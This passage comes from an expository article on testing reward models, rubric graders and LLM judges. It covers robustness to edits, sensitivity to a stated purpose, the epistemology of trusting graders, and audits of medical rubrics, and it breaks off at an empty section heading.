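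RATE is cheap to run, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at 2024 prices. It also works on scalar reward models and gives the size of an effect in points. But it averages effects across texts, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a reward model added a point for a hedge in half the summaries and subtracted one in the other half, RATE would find no effect. The tester also still has to work out from the purpose whether the attribute should matter.

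### Telling a weakness from chance

Almost any edit moves a reward model's scores a little, so a tester needs to know whether a drop is systematic. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test takes pairs of answers in which one is better and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between their scores into a probability that the model prefers the better answer. It then measures how far that probability falls when the pairs are edited. This can expose a weakness even when the model still picks the better answer. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, the model might fail on a closer pair.

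The test assumes that if an edit has no systematic effect, the probability is as likely to fall as to rise by the same amount. Zang and colleagues therefore flip the signs of the changes at random many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the real one. Suppose the probability falls for all six pairs in a small test. Only one of the 64 possible combinations of rises and falls makes every change a fall, so an average fall that large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time.

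With thousands of pairs, even a trivial drop would be statistically significant. Zang and colleagues therefore also calculate an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A reward model fails only if the drop is unlikely to be due to chance and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user chooses.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of edit to the chat questions and answers in RM-Bench. Five kinds add noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the answers, for example by lengthening them, translating them or replacing words with synonyms. With 260 tests and a 5% threshold, about 13 would show a weakness by chance even if no model had one, so they adjust the thresholds for the number of tests. They report that 21 of the 26 models failed, though their detailed results show at least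 one significant drop for 22.

Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble. Zang and colleagues suggest that the reward models rely on matching words instead of understanding the text. But they also say these two edits "alter the semantic core of the response", in which case the models' reaction may have been correct. A wrong answer in RM-Bench may differ from the right one by a single term, and a loose synonym could blur the difference. Having human annotators check whether the edits changed the meaning would help separate the two explanations.

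Zang and colleagues also tested whether their results matter for training. They took five reward models that had done well in the test and five that had done badly. With each, they trained one policy on clean data and one on data with similar edits, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The worse a reward model had done in the test, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This supports the test, but choosing ten models from the two ends of a scale will usually give a stronger correlation than choosing them at random.

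Reward Auditor's main gap is that it tests only invariance. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would always assign the better answer a probability of 0.5. No edit could lower that probability, so the model would pass all ten tests.

### A test for the trial summaries

Suppose a hospital wants to use a scalar reward model to choose summaries for doctors. Edits to Summary A, the short one with the exact figures, might include these:

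| Edit | Effect on its value to the doctor |
|---|---|
| "6%" becomes "6 in 100" | None |
| Bullet points replace the sentences | None |
| "1.1 fewer migraine days" becomes "11 fewer migraine days" | Worse |
| The drug and placebo groups swap their dropout rates | Worse |
| The note that the trial excluded people over 65 disappears | Worse |
| The note that nobody knows what happens after 12 weeks becomes a promise that the benefit lasts | Worse |

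The hospital could then test the reward model as follows.

1. State the purpose precisely. "A doctor is deciding whether to prescribe this drug to a 70-year-old with migraine" settles most questions about which edits matter, whereas "a good summary" settles very few.

2. Collect summaries of about 120 different trials. Many edits of the same summary would share its wording and quirks, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of edits spread over different summaries.

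3. Make three edits of each summary, two that should be harmless and one that should make it worse. Keep the length about the same, so that a preference for long or short texts can't pass for sensitivity to substance. If a language model writes the edits, use a program to check what it can, for instance that a format edit leaves every number intact. Chen and colleagues revised their instructions three times without stopping their model from adding phrases such as "in practice". A program that searched for such phrases solved most of the problem.

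4. Let three doctors who treat migraine decide which edits matter. Show them both versions in random order together with the full trial results, since nobody can spot a misplaced decimal point without the right figure. They should say which version is better for the stated decision, or that there is no difference, and quote the words that decided it. Keep an edit only if at least two doctors confirm the expected effect. If pairs of doctors agree less than 75% of the time about one kind of edit, drop that kind altogether, as Chen and colleagues did.

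5. Use half of the harmless edits to set a margin. A scalar reward model's score will shift slightly after nearly every edit, so find the margin that contains 95% of those shifts. If the margin is 0.4 points, a smaller shift counts as no change.

6. Calculate S from the other half of the harmless edits, as the share whose shifts stay within the margin. Calculate R from the damaging edits, as the share that lower the score by more than the margin. A rise doesn't count, because a score that goes up when a summary gets worse is a failure too.

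The procedure takes a lot of the doctors' time. With 360 pairs at two minutes each, every doctor would need 12 hours. Using only 20 edits of each kind, as in the example at the start, would take less time but would estimate R only roughly. If 6 of 20 damaging edits lower the score, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 15% to 52%. With 30 of 100, it runs from about 22% to 40%. If the doctors confirm the same share of edits as Chen and colleagues' annotators did, roughly 100 of the procedure's 120 damaging edits should remain after their check.

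Comparing two reward models takes more edits. The hospital would need about 160 damaging edits for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an R of 0.30 and one of 0.45. Testing both models on the same edits would usually reduce that number, because some edits are easier to detect than others and both models would get the same mix.

The same arithmetic applies to each kind of error. A hundred damaging edits split evenly among four kinds give only 25 of each, too few to test for an error that could harm a patient. The hospital should make more edits of the most dangerous kinds and calculate R separately for each. Suppose a reward model lowers its score for 45 of 50 summaries that lack the age limit but for only 10 of 50 with a misplaced decimal point. Its overall R is 0.55, close to that of the best judge in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it would fail to lower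 its score for four in five summaries in which a misplaced decimal point overstates the benefit tenfold.

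## Does the ranking change when the purpose changes?

A grader can respond to substance and still apply the same standard to every request. The most direct test of purpose sensitivity keeps the outputs fixed, changes the stated purpose and checks whether the order changes as it should. In the migraine example, the short, exact Summary A should rank first for the doctor with the 70-year-old patient, and the longer, plainer Summary B for the general reader. A grader can respond in four ways:

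| Ranked first for the doctor | Ranked first for the general reader | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 of 2 |
| B | B | 1 of 2 |
| A | B | 2 of 2 |
| B | A | 0 of 2 |

Any grader or rule that looks only at the outputs, and ignores the purpose, gets exactly half of such cases right. For example, a program that always picks the shorter summary is right for the doctor and wrong for the general reader. On ordinary preference pairs, however, a grader can score 90% without using the purpose if its fixed preferences happen to match the labels.

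Over many pairs, each correct reversal contributes an accuracy of 100%, each unchanged order 50% and each reversal in the wrong direction 0%. It follows that

share of pairs reversed correctly − share reversed wrongly = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 70% therefore means that correct reversals exceed wrong ones by 40 percentage points. Testers should also count the pairs in which both verdicts are right. A grader that prefers the same output for both purposes never gets both right, while one that guesses at random does so a quarter of the time.

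### When the question is missing or wrong

A grader can't adapt to a request that it doesn't use. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics use the question. They had language models solve problems and used reward models to score each solution for correctness. Then they deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's, or replaced its numbers with random ones.

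Deleting the question changed the scores least. Random numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions by a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. One reward model judged the solution as a whole, and the other, called a process reward model, judged it step by step. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four sets:

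| What the reward model saw with each solution | Whole-solution model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| The right question | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Another problem's question | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| (No reward model, one solution) | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Without seeing the question, the reward models still gave roughly three quarters of the improvement they gave with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that they understand the problem less well than has been claimed.

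The last experiment doesn't fit that conclusion well. A reward model that ignored the question would have picked equally good solutions when it was given the wrong question, but the wrong question eliminated the whole benefit. These models evidently use the question when they have it. When the question is missing, a solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it. The large effect of random numbers is also reasonable, since a correct solution to one problem is wrong for another.

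Deleting the stated purpose is a weak test of whether a grader considers the purpose. Summary B explains what a placebo is, so a grader could infer that it was written for the general public and score it as a good text of that kind. But the grader can't tell from B that its reader will be a doctor. To test whether the grader takes that into account, a tester has to change the stated reader.

### Four responses and a request for each

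*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a large test of this kind, built from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four and wrote a new request for each, describing a situation where that response would fit best. On the topic of armed robbery, it matched a two-sentence formal definition with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty response with a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also had two paraphrases.

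Zhou and Li report three measures. Pairwise accuracy is how often a grader scores the intended response above one of the others, and best-of-four accuracy is how often it scores the intended response highest. Consistency is how often the grader puts all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. The first row of this table follows from the design, and the others are results for some of the 24 graders tested:

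| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed order that ignores the request | 50.0% | 25.0% | 100.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
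| DeepSeek-V3.2, grading one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best graders adapt to the request, but much less than they should, since their correct reversals exceed their wrong ones by only 40 points. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a language-model judge with 235 billion, so size was not the main obstacle. The strongest models of 2026 might do better.

The accuracy figures probably understate how well judges do when they grade one response at a time. These judges gave whole-number grades from 1 to 10, and the accuracy formula counts a tie as a failure. A judge that gave all four responses an 8 would have an accuracy of 0%, even though it never preferred a worse response. Ties may explain why one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored only 30%, far below a coin toss.

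A grader can also score low on consistency without judging badly. When a judge ranked all four responses at once, Zhou and Li shuffled them first, so a change in the ranking could reflect the order of presentation rather than the new wording. The measure also requires the same complete order every time, but the request only determines which response should come first. The lawyer's request does not determine whether the workshop talk or another unsuitable response should come last, yet a grader that switched those two would count as inconsistent.

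Another limitation is that some requests reveal the intended style, although Zhou and Li told the model that wrote them not to name it. The lawyer asks for a "precise, objective definition", and the workshop organiser asks for a "conversational tone". A grader can match "objective" to dry prose without knowing what a legal document needs. Language models also wrote all the responses and did most of the quality control, and people inspected a fifth of the data. Since Zhou and Li report no human accuracy for comparison, some of the graders' errors may come from requests that suit more than one response.

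### Applying criteria that someone else supplies

A grader may rank answers badly for a particular user because it doesn't know what the user wants, or because it can't apply that knowledge. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that separates these two causes. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the person asking wanted the answer to address. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers covered the points, giving the first kind an average of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

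Most of the graders saw only the question and the answers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing the intended answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. When Ma and colleagues also gave it the user's list of criteria and some of the user's earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%. It could apply the criteria almost perfectly when it had them, but it often failed to guess them.

This is good evidence that a model can follow criteria, though the test was easy. Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers itself from the same lists. The intended answers also shared many more words with the lists than the other answers did, so matching words would have helped.

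The benchmark also has no reversed cases, in which a second user would be better served by the answer that avoids the points, so a grader can score above 50% by applying the same preference to every user. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the points, such as talking to one's supervisor about a problem at work, are good advice for almost anyone. The annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness. On questions about society, for example, the rejected answers averaged 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the intended answers.

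In the first of two checks for shortcuts based on style, Ma and colleagues trained simple programs to recognise the intended answers from the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", or from features such as sentence length and punctuation. The programs were right 61% to 65% of the time, which is well above chance, though Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers. On questions about the arts, the program that counted common words scored 65%, higher than 9 of the 17 general-purpose graders. That program was trained on other answers from the same benchmark and the graders were not, so the comparison doesn't show that the graders used the same cues.

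In the second check, another language model reworded every answer while keeping its meaning. The accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most about two percentage points, which shows that their general preferences are stable when vocabulary and sentence structure change. But these models had not seen the users' lists, so the result is little evidence of whether they follow criteria. The case for that depends on the jump in Gemini's accuracy.

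### A grader that takes instructions

Developers can train a reward model to use a separate input that states the purpose. An early example is SALMON, a 2023 project with an "instructable" reward model that accepted written principles. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardAnything* that SALMON's developers never released that reward model, which made its ability to follow new principles hard to study.

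RewardAnything takes a principle written in ordinary language, a prompt and a group of responses. It writes out its reasoning, gives each response a score and ranks them. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favouring clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

Four language models scored and ranked the responses for each principle, and an algorithm extracted an order on which at least three of them broadly agreed. Yu and colleagues treated this order as the correct ranking, then used reinforcement learning to train the grader itself, RewardAnything. It received a higher reward when its scores and ranking were closer to the agreed ones, and a larger penalty for reversing two responses of very different quality than for reversing two of similar quality.

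On the 50 new principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. A version that Yu and colleagues trained and tested without any principles ordered 67.4% correctly. The 14.5-point difference roughly measures how much the principles helped. On a test made up of reversed cases, the version without principles would have scored about 50%. But the responses in RABench came from ten language models of varying ability that tried to follow each principle, and the more capable ones presumably wrote better responses by most standards. A grader that favors generally good responses can therefore do fairly well without being given the principle.

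The agreed rankings still came from language models, although two people checked each one and kept only those that both considered valid. Three of the four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the graders that RABench evaluates, so their scores partly measure agreement with themselves. RewardAnything learned from rankings produced in the same way. Its accuracy shows that it can reproduce how those models apply a principle, which may differ from how a specialist would apply it.

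Its results on RM-Bench are more convincing because correctness is easier to establish there. Yu and colleagues gave it a principle that put factual accuracy before length and presentation. It picked the right answer 89.4% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, and 84.4% of the time when the wrong answer did. A Skywork scalar reward model with the same principle in its prompt scored 89.3% in the first case and 52.6% in the second. Adding a criterion to the prompt evidently does little for a reward model that wasn't trained to use one.

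Qwen3-8B, the ordinary language model on which RewardAnything is based, scored between 74% and 77% on both kinds of comparison. It was less accurate overall than RewardAnything, but style hardly affected its accuracy. RewardAnything's resistance to style may therefore come partly from Qwen3-8B, and not only from the extra training.

### Guessing the instruction from the answer

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, put the request into the score in a different way. Their method, called FLIP, shows a language model only the response and asks it to infer the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The score is the overlap in words between the inferred instruction and the real one:

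score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the inferred instruction that also appear in the real one, and recall is the share of words in the real instruction that also appear in the inferred one.

Suppose the real instruction is "Summarise this migraine trial for a doctor". If the model infers exactly that from Summary A, A scores 1. If it infers "Summarise this migraine trial for a patient" from Summary B, six of the seven words match and B scores 0.86. When the real instruction changes to "for a patient", the two scores swap. The method can therefore reverse a ranking without training on purposes, provided that each response shows who it is for. But only one of the seven words identifies the reader, so an irrelevant difference in how the inferred instructions are worded could easily affect the scores more.

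A bad answer can also fit the instruction well. If A gave the benefit as 11 fewer migraine days instead of 1.1, the model would probably infer the same instruction, and the score would not fall.

FLIP's benchmark results follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues tested it with 13 small language models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and guessing would be right 25% of the time. FLIP averaged 59.6% on questions that test whether a response stays on topic, but only 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed ordinary judge prompts by an average of 79.6%, but those prompts averaged only 17% to 21% overall with these small models, worse than guessing. FLIP can detect answers to the wrong question with little compute, but these results give little reason to use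 it for anything else.

### Cancelling out a judge's taste

A judge may also claim to assess fit with a user while rewarding something else. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, demonstrated this by telling a language model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A judge of personalisation scored its answers at 1.78 on average, against 0.81 for ordinary answers. (The stated scale runs from 1 to 10, which an average of 0.81 can't fit, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.)

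Spohn and colleagues study systems that adapt their writing to a user, and their solution extends the argument about two purposes to many preferences at once. Each simulated user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, that shows in how the user writes. A randomly drawn table links the trait to a preference for or against some property of responses, such as persuasiveness. A response then earns

reward = sum over all properties of (the user's preference for the property × the judge's score for it)

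Suppose a judge gives a response 8 for persuasiveness. If one user wants persuasive writing (a weight of +1) and another wants the opposite (−1), the response scores 8 for the first user and −8 for the second, for an average of zero. The average would still be zero if the judge's score were far too generous.

In general, a system that writes the same way for everyone has an expected reward of exactly zero. The random table doesn't depend on the system's response, so the average of each product equals the average preference times the average score, and the average preference is zero. If every set of preferences is also as likely as its opposite, such a system wins exactly half of its comparisons. A system can do better on either measure only by adapting to the user.

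The same idea provides a simple way to check a single judge. A tester can ask the judge to score how far each response follows a principle, then separately score how far it avoids that principle. The two sets of scores should put the responses in opposite orders. Suppose a judge gives a polished response 8 for being persuasive and 7 for avoiding persuasion, and gives a clumsy one 4 and 3. It ranks the polished response first both times because it is grading polish instead of persuasion.

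The two scores for one response don't have to add up to a fixed total, because avoiding a principle can mean either leaving it out or doing the opposite. For example, a flat list of facts isn't persuasive, but it isn't dissuasive either. The check also can't show that the judge assesses persuasiveness correctly, because a judge that just counted exclamation marks could also produce perfectly opposite rankings.

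### Knowing what a purpose requires

RewardAnything follows principles that specify which qualities to favour, but a purpose such as "A doctor is deciding whether to prescribe this drug to a 70-year-old" doesn't specify them. To rank the summaries for that doctor, a grader has to know that the missing age limit matters because trial patients may differ from the doctor's patient. A grader could follow every stated principle and still lack this knowledge.

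The experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that the second task is harder. When they gave reward models a user's earlier questions as raw text, accuracy fell, even though the user's wishes might in principle be inferred from those questions. They then trained a separate model to turn the questions into a list of likely criteria and gave the reward models that list instead. Accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level, but stayed well below what Gemini achieved with the real list.

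The random table in *APM* can't test for such knowledge, because Spohn and colleagues deliberately removed the link between who users are and what they want. They had a good reason, since a system could otherwise score well by relying on stereotypes. But a grader judging outputs for a real purpose needs to know that link, for example that doctors prefer to see an age limit because of the work they do.

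A hospital could test for this knowledge with pairs of summaries that doctors and general readers are known to rank in opposite order. It would run the grader on each pair twice, once with only a description of the reader and once with that reader's criteria spelled out. If the grader is right 62% of the time with the description and 93% with the criteria, it can apply the criteria well but seldom works them out from the description.

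Some pairs should be hard to rank correctly by matching words alone. Many summaries for doctors use technical terms heavily, so a grader could learn to associate "doctor" with jargon. The hospital could pair a jargon-filled summary that omits the age limit with a plain one that includes it. The plain one should rank higher for the doctor with the 70-year-old patient.

The test also needs changes of reader that should not affect the ranking, such as replacing the doctor with a pharmacist advising the same patient. Otherwise, every change in the test should reverse the ranking, and a grader that reversed its ranking whenever the description changed would pass on every pair it had ranked correctly at first.

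## Do rubrics and stated reasons justify a ranking?

Rubric graders and language-model judges can give reasons for their verdicts that a doctor can read, while a scalar reward model returns only a number. It seems natural to trust the graders that give reasons more, though philosophers disagree about whether a belief needs reasons to be justified.

### Trusting a number

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that people ordinarily count beliefs as justified when they come from processes that mostly produce true beliefs, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, and as unjustified when they come from processes that often produce false ones, such as guesswork and wishful thinking. In the simple form given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory, called process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it.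 The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to explain it. Most people, for example, recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

Laurence BonJour objected to simple reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Under simple reliabilism, his belief is justified. BonJour thought it irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. Rabinowitz treats this as one of the three most important problems for Goldman's theory in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (2006).

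Some philosophers reject the objection. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that it depends on a questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require. Wallis argues in *Internalism and Irrationality* that BonJour wrongly assumes people can easily separate their own point of view from the psychological processes behind their beliefs.

A doctor who relies on an untested reward model is in Norman's position. Suppose the model does in fact pick the more useful summary 95% of the time. On the simple reliabilist view, she is justified in accepting its picks, but on BonJour's view she isn't, because she has no grounds for trusting it.

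Once someone tests the model, the two views largely agree. Good results show the reliabilist that the process is reliable, and they give the doctor the grounds BonJour demands. Those grounds don't have to include a reason for each verdict or an account of how the model works, so a grader that returns only a number could meet both standards.

Goldman also added a condition to the simple theory. A reliably formed belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable method available that would have led her to give it up. A hospital that has 200 labelled pairs but never tests the model on them would fail this condition if the test would have shown that the model makes errors on the kind of summary in question.

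### Reliable at what?

Reliabilism is an account of what would justify the doctor's belief, but to find out whether its reward model qualifies, the hospital has to measure how often the model is right. The result depends on which cases the hospital counts. For example, one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested was usually right about maths questions but usually wrong when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt.

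Every verdict belongs to many classes, such as all of a model's verdicts, its verdicts on maths, and its verdicts on hedged answers to maths questions, and each class may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the actual one. The hospital needs something close to local reliability, so it should use the narrowest class for which it has enough test cases, such as summaries of drug trials, written by the policy it plans to use, for doctors deciding on a prescription.

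*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, adapts reliabilism to computer simulations, which often run through far more steps than anyone could follow. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a simulation can provide knowledge even if part of its working stays opaque. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. For a reward model, these could be comparisons with known right answers, tests with harmless edits, a record of earlier use, and specialists who know which errors matter.

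Durán and Formanek add that their argument extends to other uses of computers only if suitable methods are in place. A reward model is harder to justify than a bridge simulation, because engineers build the simulation from equations they have independent reasons to accept, while the reward model is based only on its training labels. Its justification therefore has to depend more on tests and track record.

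### From criteria to a reward

Stated reasons can still help someone check a particular ranking, which a success rate can't do. A grader that is right 95% of the time misranks one pair in 20, and its scores don't show which one. If a rubric grader marks a summary down for leaving out the age limit, the doctor can check the summary for it herself.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn rubric marks into a training reward. A language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted average of the marks.

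In one of their examples, a user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is risky. The table below simplifies their rubric and applies the weights from their experiments to two invented answers. One recommends 150 and explains why, without any calculation. The other calculates correctly but recommends the full 780.

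| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 at first (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the arithmetic (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the blood result (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
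| Avoids the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 | 2.7 ÷ 5.3 = 0.51 |

The answer that recommends more than five times the safe dose ranks higher. If a developer doubles the weight of the safe-dose criterion to 2.0, the cautious answer scores 3.6 ÷ 6.3, or 0.57, and the other scores 0.43. Changing the weights reverses the order, as it did with the two migraine summaries.

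A weighted average also lets several small merits make up for one dangerous error, which a doctor choosing between these two answers would not accept.

### What training on rubrics improved

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. In one experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on another 1,000 prompts. The table gives the scores when the reward was a judge's simple grade from 1 to 10 and when the judge had a rubric. The judge saw a reference answer (an example of a good answer) in the first row, and the rubric's writer saw one in the second.

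| Source of the reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple grade | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both columns, but a reference answer alone helped almost as much. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest version and the simple grade with a reference answer had nearly equal scores (32.0% and 31.7%), which doesn't support their claim that even this version clearly beat the simple grade. Rubrics written by physicians produced a score of 34.8%, about the same as rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers.

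HealthBench also favours this kind of training, because it too scores answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the policy may have learned some of that model's grading tendencies. A test with multiple-choice science questions avoids both problems. On that test, rubric training led to scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on simple grades, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

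The weights seem to have made little difference. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the complete rubrics. In the version that performed best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade instead of adding up marks, so nobody could see how it had weighed the safe dose against the arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. A developer may therefore have to choose between the better training signal and the one whose reasons people can inspect.

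Researchers have since combined rubrics with programs that check answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that mixing rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones outperformed using either alone. Other researchers wrote rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a program that compares only final answers would miss.

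### Do doctors agree with the marks?

A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small ones, which also need checking. HealthBench's developers compared marks from its grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with physicians' marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' 60,896 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion.

GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for the "met" labels and one for the "not met" labels, each combining precision and recall. It is more informative than accuracy because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

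HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This supports using GPT-4.1's marks in place of another physician's, at least for the criteria checked. But the comparison covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, while the benchmark has about 48,000, most specific to one conversation. It also tests only marks on individual criteria, so it can't show whether the criteria's weights rank responses correctly.

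Physicians gave different marks in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as how strict they are, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the disagreement, so better-written test cases would help only a little.

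Physicians can agree on whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric even if the rubric measures the wrong thing. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven leading language models met between 40% and 52% when marked by a GPT-5.1 grader that Zheng and colleagues describe as strict.

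The models may have given better advice, but a long list of criteria also rewards thoroughness. A doctor who writes three useful sentences will miss many points on a list of 30. Whether that makes the answer worse depends on what the reader needs.

Zheng and colleagues also changed how the marks combine. Their score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria, and increasing credit from ten upward. Suppose one model meets nine criteria in each of two cases, while another meets none in the first case and 18 in the second. Both meet 30% of the criteria on average. With the threshold, the first model scores 0% and the second 21%, although the second gave one patient a worthless answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, because all the criteria count equally, an answer could pass the threshold while missing the only one that matters for safety.

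### Auditing the rubric

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as part of the measuring instrument, because the same judge gives different scores with a different rubric. They audit reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts, in four ways, including structure, reliability and fit with preferences. The structural checks include whether each criterion measures only one thing and whether a judge can assess it from the answer. Reliability includes whether different judges give similar scores. Fit with preferences is how often a judge using the rubric picks the answer that people preferred.

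The fourth is robustness. One language model writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and another checks whether they violate it. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that violate the intent and still score at least 7 out of 10.

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from their own method with those from five others. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ extract criteria from preference data, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The table gives averages over four datasets. For agreement between judges, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

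| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on preferences | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 44% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that no source is at once reliable, robust and good at predicting preferences. These measures need to be considered separately because Auto-Rubric has the best accuracy and the lowest fool rate, yet judges who use it agree least. Judges who use Inverse CAI agree fairly well but are easy to fool.

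AgentEval comes closer to meeting all three conditions than the conclusion suggests. It has the highest agreement, the second-lowest fool rate, and accuracy half a point below the best. Its main weakness in the audit is its generic criteria. The conclusion is still reasonable in absolute terms, because a rubric that lets a third of bad answers through is hardly robust, and an agreement of 0.58 is modest.

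Each repair helps with one problem. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6% when the rubrics kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Rewriting criteria, for instance by capping the score of an answer with a serious fault, lowered the fool rate from 46% to 36% but barely changed agreement. A cap would also fix the bicarbonate rubric, because correct arithmetic could then no longer make up for a dangerous dose.

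The fool rates are approximate, because three people who checked the exploits the verifying model had identified confirmed 72.7% of them. Language models also did almost all the other work. Accuracy on preferences measures only agreement with what the raters preferred.

A rubric can even make a judge worse. Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge in the study, did worse with the rubric repaired for accuracy than with no rubric. But Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judges most. This may be because their rubrics were specific to each prompt, and checking for a stated dose may be easier for a small judge than applying 20 general principles.

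### Does the explanation cause the verdict?

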